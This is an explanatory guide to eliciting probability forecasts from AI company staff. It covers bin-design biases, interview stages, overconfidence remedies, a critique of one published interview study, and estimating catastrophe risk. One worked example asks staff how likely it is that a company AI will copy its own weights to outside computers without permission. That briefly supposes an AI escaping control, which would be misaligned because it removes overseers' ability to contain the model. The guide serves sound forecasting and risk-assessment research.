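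Asking for quantiles of a date has the same problem as asking for a 50% year, because some experts doubt that the event will ever happen. The interviewer can first ask how likely the event is to ever happen, then ask for the three dates assuming it does.

*How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons' Beliefs* used the chips-and-bins method with vets who treat sheep for footrot. Each vet got 20 five-pence coins, each representing a 5% probability, and stuck them with putty onto a laminated sheet marked with ranges. The vets practised on examples first and could move their coins afterwards. With this method, the expert sees the whole distribution take shape, and it always adds up to 100%. Morris, Oakley and Crowe (2014), in *A web-based tool for eliciting probability distributions from experts*, offer an on-screen version that also accepts quartiles. However, experts can't place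 less than one chip, so 20 chips can't express a 1% chance.

There isn't much evidence for preferring one format to another. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that nearly all the usual recommendations lacked experimental support. In *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments*, people answered consistently with percentages, odds and pie diagrams, although consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA Applied on Artificial Thymus*, respondents preferred four fixed intervals to a histogram, which they found harder, though it seemed to give more precise results. AI researchers are used to reading histograms, so for them the main drawback is the time it takes. In a one-hour interview with ten questions, it makes sense to use chips or quantiles for the one or two quantities that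 matter most and free percentages for the rest.

### How bins pull answers towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, asked MBA students which business school would come top of the next *Business Week* ranking. One group assigned probabilities to six options: Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford, Wharton and none of these. The other group had only two options, Wharton and "Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford, or another school". The median probability for Wharton was 30% with six options and 60% with two. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, points out that both groups read the same names, so forgetting the other named schools can't explain the second group's higher estimate.

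Fox and Clemen think this happens because people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. That starting point is about 17% with six options and 50% with two. Psychologists call the effect partition dependence because the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. Decision analysts show it too, though usually less strongly.

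Benjamin describes a market experiment by Sonnemann and colleagues that tested whether the choice of ranges affects people's answers because they reasonably assume the ranges are about equally likely. The experimenters told traders which ranges other groups were trading. Splitting a range in two still raised its total price, and the difference lasted for all eight weeks.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four older experiments with 603 Americans, changing only the wording of each question. Three of the four also found the effect, though it was mostly smaller than in the originals. In one, people gave a job applicant a 60% chance of success on average when the wording suggested two possible outcomes, and 48% when it suggested ten. The fourth experiment, which asked which share price would rise most, showed no clear effect.

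Even when staff can answer with any percentage, a yes-or-no question pulls answers towards 50% because it has two options. When a 1990 survey asked how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer from smoking, the average answer was 43, which is far too high. Benjamin suspects that having only two outcomes to consider contributed to the overestimate. Staff who give surprisingly high probabilities for a rare disaster may be showing the same effect.

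### A date forecast in four bins, then in six

Suppose an interviewer asks when an AI system will first pass the research test from the section on wording, and offers four date ranges. The expert is fairly confident that it will happen soon. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a weighted average of the real belief and an equal share:

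stated probability = w × belief + (1 − w) × 1/n

Here *n* is the number of bins and *w* is the weight on the belief. If the expert is pulled halfway towards equal shares, *w* is 0.5. With four bins, a belief of 40% becomes half of 40% plus half of 25%, or 32.5%.

Then the interviewer splits the last range into "2035–2044", "2045 or later" and "never". The expert privately gives these 5%, 3% and 2%. There are now six bins, so an equal share is 16.7%.

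| Date range | Belief | Answer with four bins | Answer with six bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 40% | 32.5% | 28.3% |
| 2028–2029 | 30% | 27.5% | 23.3% |
| 2030–2034 | 20% | 22.5% | 18.3% |
| 2035 or later, or never | 10% | 17.5% | 30.0% (10.8 + 9.8 + 9.3) |

The expert has learned nothing between the two versions, yet their stated chance of a long wait rises from 17.5% to 30%, three times what they believe. Their stated probability that it happens by the end of 2029 falls from 60% to 52%, when they actually believe it is 70%. If we spread each range's probability evenly over its years, the median date moves from April to November 2029. Based on their actual beliefs, it would be around the end of August 2028. An organiser could make the reported timelines longer just by adding late bins.

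A large survey can measure this pull by giving each version to a random half of the staff. In the example, the last range has one of the four bins in the first version and three of the six in the second, so its equal share rises by 25 percentage points, from 25% to 50%. The answers rise by half as much, 12.5 points, so *w* = 0.5. The analyst can then work back to the belief: (17.5 − 12.5) / 0.5 = 10%.

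A cautious statistician wouldn't rely heavily on that correction, because with a single weight, the two Wharton medians would imply a real belief of 150%. The split survey is better for detecting a problem than for removing it. In online surveys, people also anchor on their own earlier answers, which adds a second distortion. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) extends the model to estimate both distortions.

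A simpler remedy in an interview is to let the expert set the boundaries. The interviewer asks for a date that the event is equally likely to fall before or after, then asks the expert to split each half in the same way. This produces four ranges with a 25% chance each, so a pull towards equal shares doesn't distort them. It can still distort the unequal ranges created by the 10th and 90th percentiles, which is a reason to prefer quartiles when the middle of the distribution matters more than the extremes.

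### Fifty per cent and other round numbers

Surveys about unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, have often produced a suspicious spike of answers at 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found in two studies that the spike disappeared when people chose from a scale with explicit options. With an open question, some people apparently say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. These answers distort the average most when the event is rare. If 80 people give it 5% and 20 people with no idea say 50%, the average is 14%.

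Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, tested visual scales on 5,366 people in the Netherlands, who judged their chances of events such as dying or catching flu. Some typed a percentage, some clicked on a line from 0% to 100%, and some used a line that magnified the area around their click. Answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100% made up 31% of the typed answers and 5% of those on the plain line. Part of that gap arose because the line recorded two decimal places, and hardly anyone can click on exactly 50.00%. With all answers rounded to whole numbers, the shares were 32% and 15%, and the share of 50% answers was only four percentage points lower on the line.

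Answers given on the plain line were no less informative than typed ones. They matched people's age, health and later behaviour about as well, and occasionally better. But the line helped most with people who struggle with numbers, so AI researchers will probably benefit less.

An interviewer can ask what a respondent means by 50%. Bruine de Bruin and Carman's follow-up question offers answers such as "a relatively good estimate", "no idea about the chances" and "no one can know the chances". An employee who picks "no idea" should be recorded as giving no estimate. In their earlier *Measuring risk perceptions* (2011), Bruine de Bruin and Carman set out to test whether 50% means "I don't know" more often than other answers do. For surveys that are already finished, *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) gives a method for redistributing the excess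 50% answers.

Other round numbers are less misleading. If all of someone's answers are multiples of ten, "30%" probably means between 25% and 35%, a difference that rarely changes a decision. Rounding near zero can change a decision, because a person who rounds 0.4% to 0% has called a rare event impossible. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, asked people about the chances of catching swine flu and dying from it. Anyone who answered between 0% and 1% got a second question with finer options. Fewer people then said 0%, and the revised answers better predicted attitudes and behaviour.

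Showing everyone the magnified low end from the start is riskier. In *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*, Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005) found that magnifying the 0–1% range also lowered estimates for likely events. For example, patients with high blood pressure gave lower estimates of their own chances of a heart attack or stroke.

### What people mean by "unlikely"

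Respondents are most comfortable answering in words, but these answers are the least useful to analysts because people interpret the same word differently. Of 19 professional avalanche forecasters in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, ten took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pooled studies of how people translate such words into numbers. "Rare" averaged 10% and "very likely" averaged 84%, with a wide spread around both.

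"Unlikely" is particularly ambiguous. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research in which people mostly associated the word with outcomes that never happen. A safety researcher who calls an accident "unlikely" could therefore mean that it has a 20% chance of happening or that it won't happen.

Some organisations define probability words in advance, but their definitions differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% to NATO. Readers also often ignore such definitions, as *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes. In an experiment with 1,202 people, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found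 that numbers, with or without words, kept people closer to the intended meaning than words alone did. If a questionnaire needs both, the number should come first. People who read "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to err towards the extreme low end, while those who read "20% chance (unlikely)" erred about equally in both directions.

When an interviewee says "unlikely", the interviewer should accept it as the start of an answer and ask what number they have in mind.

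### Seven bins for a rare event

If staff are asked how likely it is that, by the end of 2028, one of the company's AI systems will copy its own weights (the trained numbers that make it work) to outside computers without permission, most will probably give a low figure. The scale therefore has to separate 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. A single bin for everything below 50%, which Anthropic used in a staff survey on another subject, would put those two answers together.

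People like to give figures such as 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, which makes these figures poor boundaries between bins. If 1% were a boundary, someone who thinks "about 1%" could tick the bin on either side. Boundaries at threes, such as 0.3% and 3%, put the popular answers well inside the bins. The last column of the table shows invented answers for 40 hypothetical employees.

| Bin | The same in frequencies | Round answer inside it | Employees |
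|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.003% | Fewer than 3 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 4 |
| 0.003% to 0.03% | 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 6 |
| 0.03% to 0.3% | 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 8 |
| 0.3% to 3% | 3 in 1,000 to 3 in 100 | 1% | 10 |
| 3% to 30% | 3 in 100 to 30 in 100 | 10% | 8 |
| 30% to 70% | 30 in 100 to 70 in 100 | 50% | 3 |
| Above 70% | More than 70 in 100 | 90% | 1 |

People who mean "fifty-fifty" also fall in the bin from 30% to 70%, so the interviewer knows whom to ask about it. If a company's policy requires extra safeguards at 10%, the scale also needs a boundary there, with wording such as "at least 10%" to show which bin includes exactly 10%.

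The scale also introduces bias. Five of its seven bins are below 30%, so respondents can infer what sort of answer the organiser expects, and anyone without an opinion may choose the middle bin, 0.3% to 3%. Gurmankin and colleagues' results with patients suggest that this can lower honest answers too. A two-step version reduces the risk by first asking everyone for a free percentage, then showing the finer bins only to those who say less than 3%. In a large survey, the organiser could give a random half of the staff the two-step version. A big difference between the halves would mean that the scale was influencing the answers.

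### Analysing answers that are only ranges

Some results need no assumptions. In the invented data, 12 of the 40 employees, or 30%, put the chance at 3% or more. The two middle answers both fall between 0.3% and 3%, so the median does too.

The mean is much less certain. Placing every employee at the bottom of their bin gives 4.7%, and placing them at the top gives 14.6%. Analysts often use bin midpoints, which here gives 9.6%, but that is only halfway between the two limits and no better supported than other values between them. The midpoint is also ambiguous on a scale that rises by factors of ten. For a bin of 3% to 30%, it is 16.5% using the arithmetic mean and 9.5% using the geometric mean.

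The four people in the top two bins contribute at least four percentage points to the mean. If the three who ticked 30% to 70% had no idea of the answer, leaving them out lowers the limits on the mean to 2.6% and 10.1%. Asking those three a follow-up question would therefore improve this result more than any statistical refinement.

With enough answers, an analyst can also fit a curve to them. Let F(x) be the share of staff whose probability is below *x*. The chance that a randomly chosen employee ticks the bin from *a* to *b* is then F(b) − F(a). The analyst assumes a general shape for F and looks for the version that makes the actual answers most likely, by maximising the product over all respondents:

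L = ∏ [F(bᵢ) − F(aᵢ)]

Statisticians call this a likelihood for interval-censored data. A bell curve for the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), is a reasonable shape to try because it keeps every probability between 0% and 100%. For the 40 employees, the best fit has a median of about 0.4%. This estimate is more precise than "between 0.3% and 3%" only because of the assumed curve, so it is worth trying a second shape and publishing the limits next to the estimate.

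The same formula handles mixed answers. If an employee typed "10%" and seems to round to the nearest ten, that answer can be entered as 5% to 15%, alongside the bins colleagues ticked. This helps a company compare surveys that used different scales. But wide bins can hide a change completely, since someone who moves from 4% to 25% in a year ticks the same box both times. Asking for a best single number after the tick would reveal the change and takes a few seconds.

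## Running the interview

A respondent in a good forecasting interview may talk for half an hour before the interviewer asks for a number. Staël von Holstein and Matheson write that a typical SRI session took 30 to 90 minutes, and that in about half of cases the preparation took longer than the questions about probability. An hour is therefore enough for one important quantity and perhaps two or three yes-or-no events. A questionnaire would cover more, but the SRI analysts found that people who worked without an interviewer often gave poor answers, even if they were trained in statistics. The analysts had a financial interest in this finding because they sold interviews.

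Suppose the respondent manages a research team at a frontier developer, and the interviewer wants to know how much faster the team will work by the end of 2028.

### Motivate: five minutes

The interviewer first explains what the answers are for and finds out what worries the respondent. Managers are used to having their forecasts turned into targets. In the SRI manual's sample session, Ed Smallcastle, a marketing man forecasting sales of a new machine, boasts that as a salesman he beat his estimates by 400% every year, a sign that he will probably forecast low. A research manager who expects someone to hold the team to a forecast has the same reason to be cautious.

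Experts also give narrow ranges because they think they are supposed to know the answer. The interviewer can deal with both problems at once:

> I'm not asking you to commit your team to anything, and I don't expect you to know the answer. I want to find out how sure you are. If you're very unsure, a wide range is the right answer.

The manual recommends taking extensive notes, because people argue more fairly when their reasons are on record. This advice suits a company planning a product, but staff who fear for their jobs may say less when they see everything being written down. The interviewer should therefore ask before taking notes.

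### Structure: ten minutes

Next the interviewer and the respondent agree on exactly what the question means. It helps to let the respondent choose the unit, since someone who plans projects in weeks will find "weeks" easier than "a percentage speed-up". The agreed question might be:

> Your last project took 12 weeks. Suppose that in December 2028 a team of the same size, with the same computing budget, starts a project that is just as hard. How many weeks will it take to get an equally useful result?

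The interviewer then asks what could make the project faster or slower, and keeps asking "What else?" According to the manual, people who say they have thought of everything usually haven't. The interviewer also asks what the respondent is taking for granted. Smallcastle's interviewer learned that his first estimate covered only customers in accounting by asking what might push sales above his highest figure. A research manager may be assuming that the company will still have enough chips, or that no new law will restrict what AI systems can do unsupervised. For each assumption, the interviewer either writes it into the question or asks the manager to allow for the chance that it is wrong. Otherwise the range will be too narrow, and the manager will blame a miss on a new law that nobody could have expected.

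### Condition: fifteen minutes

In this stage the respondent goes through the evidence, and the interviewer tries to keep them from basing their answer on only the most recent or most familiar piece.

Availability is the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In Kahneman and Tversky's example in the manual, most people think the letter K is more common as the first letter of English words than as the third, when it is actually more common as the third. They make this mistake because words are easier to recall by their first letter.

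A new model release is very easy to recall. It is recent and dramatic, and the manager has probably heard about the same impressive result from five colleagues, which feels like five pieces of evidence. The manual's remedy for a striking new report is to go back to the time before it arrived. For a model released last week, the interviewer could ask:

> What would you have said a month ago, before you tried this model? How well did your first impressions of the last two models hold up? Given that, what do you think now?

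The manager's forecast may still differ greatly from last month's. Some releases are important news, and the questions are only meant to make the manager weigh the new model against everything else.

Past projects are useful evidence too. If the manager can say how much project times fell in each of the last three years, the forecast has a starting point that doesn't depend on the latest demonstration. The less predictable the quantity, the closer the estimate should stay to the average of similar cases. The manual suggests telling respondents that things are "rarely as good as one hopes nor as bad as one fears".

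Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting it too little. The number can come from the company's plan or a published forecast. It can also come from the interviewer, who therefore shouldn't offer examples like "say, four weeks". Smallcastle's estimate of 1,000 machines turned out to be the official forecast, which he defended as "a nice, round number". When a respondent relies on a figure like this, the interviewer can ask what other figures people have mentioned and why. The manual also lets the interviewer suggest extreme values to move the respondent away from the first number, but it seems safer to let respondents think of their own.

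The most useful question in this stage requires the respondent to look back from the future: "It's 2029, and the project took 11 weeks, hardly less than today. What happened?" The interviewer then asks the same about a project that took four days. People find it fairly easy to explain an outcome once they are told it has happened, even hypothetically, and their explanations bring up evidence and assumptions they hadn't mentioned.

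### Encode: twenty minutes

Now the interviewer asks for numbers. For a yes-or-no event, the SRI analysts liked to use a probability wheel, a disc with adjustable orange and blue sectors. The respondent chooses between two bets with the same prize, one that the event happens and one that the wheel stops on orange. The interviewer changes the amount of orange until the respondent has no preference between the bets. If the respondent has no preference when 30% of the wheel is orange, their probability for the event is 30%.

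A coloured bar on a shared screen would serve the same purpose as the wheel. The interviewer should start with two easy choices, the first with far too little orange and the second with far too much, so that the respondent gets used to the task. The wheel only works for probabilities between about 10% and 90%, because people can't tell very thin sectors apart. AI researchers may find it childish and prefer to give a number. That's fine for most questions, but the SRI analysts found that many people who preferred to give numbers later had little confidence in them.

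When the forecast is of a quantity, the interviewer asks about several values in no particular order. For the length of a project, they might ask for the chance that it takes less than eight weeks, then less than three, then less than six. The interviewer plots the answers where the respondent can't see them, because people who see a curve forming tend to give answers that fit it.

### Ranges that are too narrow

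Experts tend to be overconfident when they give ranges. In a 1975 review that Staël von Holstein and Matheson reprint, Kahneman and Tversky reported that the truth fell outside people's 80% ranges about 50% of the time, instead of 20%, for experts and non-experts alike.

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a remedy that changes only the question. In the usual three-point format, the organiser sets the confidence level and the expert gives a low value, a high value and a best guess. In the four-step format, the expert also chooses the confidence level. For the research project, the four questions would be:

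1. Realistically, what is the smallest number of weeks it could take?
2. Realistically, what is the largest number?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number will be between your smallest and largest?

Suppose the manager answers two weeks, ten weeks, six weeks and 70%. To compare this with a colleague's 90% range, the analyst has to convert both to the same level. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, use a simple formula, where *L*, *U* and *B* are the lowest, highest and best estimates, *C* is the stated confidence and *S* is the level the analyst wants:

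lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

At 80%, the manager's range becomes 1.4 to 10.6 weeks. The formula is only a convention and sometimes gives impossible results. For example, someone who is 50% sure that an event will happen between 2027 and 2030, with 2028 as the best estimate, would get a 90% range that starts early in 2026. It is better to ask respondents whether they accept the converted range.

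Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that in three studies with 21, 24 and 34 experts on disease or ecology, 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. That is much better than the 50% in earlier studies, but those studies asked different people different questions. Two of the three studies made a fairer test by comparing formats directly, and the four-step format did better than the three-point format by 0.61 standard deviations. The uncertainty range is 0.04 to 1.18, so the real benefit could be large or close to nothing.

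Another common remedy is to ask for the extremes before the best estimate, so that the best estimate can't become an anchor. Mandel and colleagues tested this on 550 Americans and Canadians, who answered questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. Everyone gave a lowest value, a highest value, a confidence level and a best estimate, but half gave the best estimate first and the rest gave it last. The order didn't clearly affect how wide the ranges were or how often they contained the truth. Once converted to an 80% confidence level, the ranges contained the truth 62% to 67% of the time, depending on the experiment. The best estimates were slightly more accurate when they came last, with an average error of about 20 percentage points instead of 22.

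The participants were members of the public filling in an online form, and nobody asked them to explain their extremes. An interviewer who does ask might get better results. Asking for the extremes first takes no extra effort, so it is still worth doing, but it shouldn't be the only precaution.

Asking people why their answer might be wrong has somewhat better support. Mandel and colleagues describe an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which people made an estimate, imagined that it was wrong, thought about why, and then made a second one. The average of the two was more accurate than the average of two estimates made without this instruction. This shows that the method improves best estimates, but not that it widens ranges. An interviewer can do this in about a minute by asking, "Suppose the real figure is outside your range. What did you miss?"

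The confidence level matters as well. Mandel and colleagues cite a study by Budescu and Du in which 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. They also report that people are less overconfident when they give the two ends of a range as separate answers. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010), people judged the likelihood of every interval across all possible outcomes, much as they do in the chips method. This reduced overconfidence, and the same people considered more possibilities when they later gave ordinary ranges. An interviewer with two important quantities to ask about could therefore use chips for the first and the four-step question for the second.

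None of these experiments involved AI company staff. Test questions are unlikely to show which respondents are overconfident, because studies rarely include enough questions, as *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2022) shows.

### Verify: ten minutes

The interviewer now shows the respondent what the answers imply and asks whether they look right. Smallcastle first gave a one in ten chance of selling more than 3,000 machines, and later a 5% chance of selling more than 2,500. These can't both be true, and he lowered the first figure when the interviewer pointed this out.

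The interviewer can make mistakes too. At one point Smallcastle has no preference between betting on sales above 1,000 and betting on a wheel that is 45% orange. The manual then records a 45% chance of sales *below* 1,000, when it should be 55%. An interviewer who repeats each answer as a full sentence ("So you think there's a 45% chance of selling more than 1,000?") would probably catch this.

Another good check is to ask about the same event with a different deadline. People often judge how strongly a situation tends towards an outcome but overlook how much time there is for it to happen. If the manager gives nearly the same probability for an event by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2029, the interviewer should ask what could happen in the two extra years.

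The pattern of an interviewee's answers may reveal an unstated question that the forecast depends on. Suppose the manager thinks the project will take about two weeks or about nine, but probably not five. This may be because the project's length depends on whether AI systems can run experiments overnight without supervision. The interviewer can then ask how likely it is that they can, and how long the project would take if they can and if they can't.

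Finally, the interviewer offers a few bets based on the finished answers. If the manager has given a 20% chance that the project takes more than eight weeks, the interviewer asks whether they would rather bet on that or on a spinning wheel landing on orange, where orange covers 20% of the wheel. A manager who clearly prefers one of the bets doesn't believe the 20%.

### Field's 14 questions

Field and colleagues published the full script of their interviews, so readers can see where the wording may have influenced the answers. The script opens with a question about the participant's own work. Six questions then cover how AI might speed up AI research, two cover what organisations will do with such systems, and five cover risks and rules. With 14 questions in 40 to 60 minutes, each gets about three or four minutes. That is enough time to learn what people think, but not to go through the stages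 above for any one forecast.

Much of the script is well designed. The interviewer asks what participants expect before mentioning anyone else's forecast. The script also includes questions about whether they are sceptical of an intelligence explosion and whether measures against the risks could do more harm than good. The team also often asked what evidence would change a participant's mind. Every interviewer should copy that question, because the answers suggest events to forecast.

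The definitions are weaker. The interviewers told participants that "ASARA", their term for AI systems that automate AI research, meant systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. They kept the definition broad to avoid leading participants. But coding assistants already contribute meaningfully, so when two participants say how worried they are about ASARA, one could be discussing current tools and the other a complete replacement for human researchers.

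The paper also defines an intelligence explosion in two ways: as "exponential growth" in AI capabilities in its list of terms, and as "explosive growth" that is "beyond our comprehension" in the script. An interviewee could expect the first and doubt the second. A team should choose one definition and have interviewers read it word for word.

The fourth question is whether participants have read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Those who didn't know it heard a summary. Even the date in the title could anchor participants' forecasts. According to the SRI manual, a coherent story can also make its ending seem more likely, even if that ending depends on several unlikely steps. The question about an intelligence explosion comes only two questions later. The team could have moved the *AI 2027* question to the end, or described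 a slower scenario alongside it.

The fifth question is whether participants imagine any ways of ASARA "feeding back on itself in a positive feedback loop". It includes an example of one, but doesn't mention what might weaken the loop. All but one participant acknowledged that AI could improve itself autonomously. Many would probably have said so anyway, but a more balanced question would make the result more convincing: "As AI does more of the research, what will make further progress easier, and what will make it harder?"

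### Adding numbers to the script

The script has no question about probabilities, though some participants came close to giving a forecast. One company researcher assumed that the length of task AI can complete would keep doubling every four months, and thought that reaching 40-hour tasks might take another five doublings. That makes 20 months, or roughly spring 2027. Following up with "How likely is it to happen by then?" would have produced a scorable forecast.

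*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) shows how to combine open and numerical questions. McLean asked 17 AI safety experts what the first human-level AI would look like, and then asked for a 60% or 90% range for its date. One interviewee, Daniel Filan, doubted that numbers would add much to what he had already said. Numbers make it easier to compare respondents' views, but they have to come from the respondents. For a chart of how many major breakthroughs human-level AI would need, McLean asked only some interviewees and inferred the others' answers from "the vibe of the conversation". The wording of the questions also changed gradually between interviews, which makes the answers harder to compare.

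Two of Field's questions would be easy to extend. The fifth also asks how ASARA will change the rate of AI progress, and the interviewer could follow it with the four-step question about the 12-week project. The eighth asks whether organisations will release models that greatly speed up AI research or keep them internal. After the open discussion, the interviewer could add:

> Suppose that in 2027 a frontier company finds that its newest model lets its researchers finish projects in a third of the time. What is the probability that ordinary customers can buy access to the same model, not a weaker version, within six months?

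The question includes the phrase "not a weaker version" because one participant expected companies to keep their best models and sell cheaper ones derived from them. Before asking for the number, the interviewer should also ask how the company might have reached that position. The SRI manual warns that people think about what a condition would cause but forget what they can infer from it about the rest of the world. If one company has such a model, its competitors may be close behind, which changes how much it gains by keeping the model to itself.

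### Turning recordings into counts

Field and colleagues transcribed their recordings with either a private copy of OpenAI's Whisper or the commercial service Otter.AI. The private copy is safer for interviews with company staff, because an outside service receives the respondent's voice before anyone has anonymised the interview.

The researchers coded the transcripts, which means they labelled passages that expressed a particular idea. The first author, who had also done interviews, read the transcripts and created the codes. Anthropic's model Claude then sorted the participants into categories for the charts, such as those who expected internal deployment and those who expected public release. Claude processed one anonymised transcript at a time and could record that the participant expressed no clear position. It also had to supply exact quotes and mark the position as explicit or implied,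 which makes its decisions easier to check.

The example prompt also gave Claude the participant's type of organisation. The study's best-known finding is that company researchers and academics think differently. If Claude associated academics with scepticism, it might have interpreted their ambiguous answers as sceptical and made the difference look larger. The effect may be small or absent, but leaving out the type of organisation would have removed the doubt.

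The authors acknowledge that they didn't calculate agreement between coders, because only one person developed the codes. They report no comparison between Claude's categories and a human's either. The usual check is to have a second person code the same transcripts without seeing the first set of codes. The raw percentage of agreement is too flattering, since two coders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

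kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On the release question, 10 participants expected companies to keep the models internal, six gave a mixed answer, four expected public release and five gave unclear answers. If a second coder used each category as often as the first did, the two would agree on 28% of transcripts by chance. Agreement on 20 of the 25 transcripts would then give a kappa of 0.72, which most researchers would consider good. The five disagreements would also show which categories need clearer rules.

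The paper reports that 17 participants expected more internal-only models, but its chart puts only 10 in the "internal" group, presumably because the first count includes people with mixed views. Clearer rules might also explain this difference.

Counts of spontaneous remarks need even more care, because they show only how many people held a view and thought it worth mentioning. McLean makes this point about his own results. Competitive advantage came up in 12 of his interviews as a reason for secrecy, but the other 13 participants didn't necessarily disagree. If the number matters, the interviewer has to ask every participant about the view.

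### One at a time or in a group

A private interview gives one person's view with the reasons for it. In a group, people can share evidence and discover that they have understood a question differently. Three procedures are meant to provide these benefits without letting the loudest or most senior person decide the answer.

In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, without having to meet. In the Sheffield framework, experts first write down their own judgements, giving upper and lower limits before a best estimate, and then meet to discuss them. A facilitator helps the group agree on one probability distribution that an impartial observer could reasonably hold after listening to the discussion.

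In the IDEA protocol, experts investigate the question and give private estimates, discuss the anonymous results openly, and then make a second private estimate. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* calls the protocol "Delphi-style" and lists intelligence analysis among its uses.

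*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C. The study randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and later compared their estimates with the actual data. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the second round improved both, partly because the discussion cleared up ambiguous wording. But the participants were recruited through a conference and professional networks, so probably few of them had to argue with their own boss.

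Smallcastle's interview shows how a boss and an employee can defer to each other's estimates. Asked about a high sales figure, Smallcastle says, "Anything my boss is behind, I'm behind." At the end he asks to see his boss's estimate, and the interviewer replies that the boss plans to rely almost entirely on Smallcastle's. A company that averaged the two estimates would mistake one opinion for two.

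IDEA is the best of the three methods for colleagues at the same company, and its first round should be private interviews. The Sheffield framework is a poor fit because it seeks agreement, and a junior researcher can't easily hold out against the person who decides on promotions. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA and kept the scores anonymous in both rounds, without seeking consensus, to avoid peer pressure. Anonymous scores don't help much if the discussion takes place in front of a manager, so managers should have their own group. The groups should also be small. In *Co-designing and building an expert-elicited non-parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of an oyster parasite, the organisers split 18 experts into two groups because discussion works best with fewer than ten people.

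The interviewer should reword the reasons before showing them to the group, so that the team can't tell who wrote them. For example, "The training run we stopped in March convinced me" could become "a recent failure convinced me". The full procedure takes much longer than an hour per person, and the oyster workshop alone lasted two days, so a company should save it for one or two forecasts that will affect a decision.

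A written Delphi study is more practical than a group meeting when the experts work for competing companies, because they can't discuss unreleased models in the same room. Interviewers should speak to staff one at a time when asking whether managers ignore safety concerns, since even in a carefully run group, colleagues can see who raised concerns.

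## Asking for the probability of catastrophe

Someone who estimates the probability that AI will wipe out humanity has no past frequency to start from, because it has never happened. If it does happen, nobody will be alive to check whether the estimate was too low. A manager who forecasts how long a project will take, by contrast, can start from past projects and will learn in a few years whether the forecast was accurate.

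Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose one expert gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance per decade, another gives it 10%, and you find them equally credible. After ten years without a catastrophe, you should favour the first expert by only 52% to 48%. In *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), the columnist Tim Harford recalls that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, dealt with vague predictions by tying them to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. He also cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

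A partial remedy is to ask about smaller disasters as well. Tetlock is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters predict losses from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Enough of the smaller disasters may happen to show whether the forecasters are any good, though a forecaster who predicts billion-pound losses well could still be wrong about extinction.

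Small probabilities are also hard to judge. Most people can't feel the tenfold difference between 1% and 0.1%. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so the figures could be too high or too low.

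Staff have a personal stake in how they answer. An employee who answers 20% has to explain, at least to themselves, why they still work at the company, while one who answers 0.01% may look naive to colleagues whose main worry is catastrophe.

### From $100 billion in damage to extinction

Studies can use "catastrophe" to mean very different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A single bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. The experts thought that if the world carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

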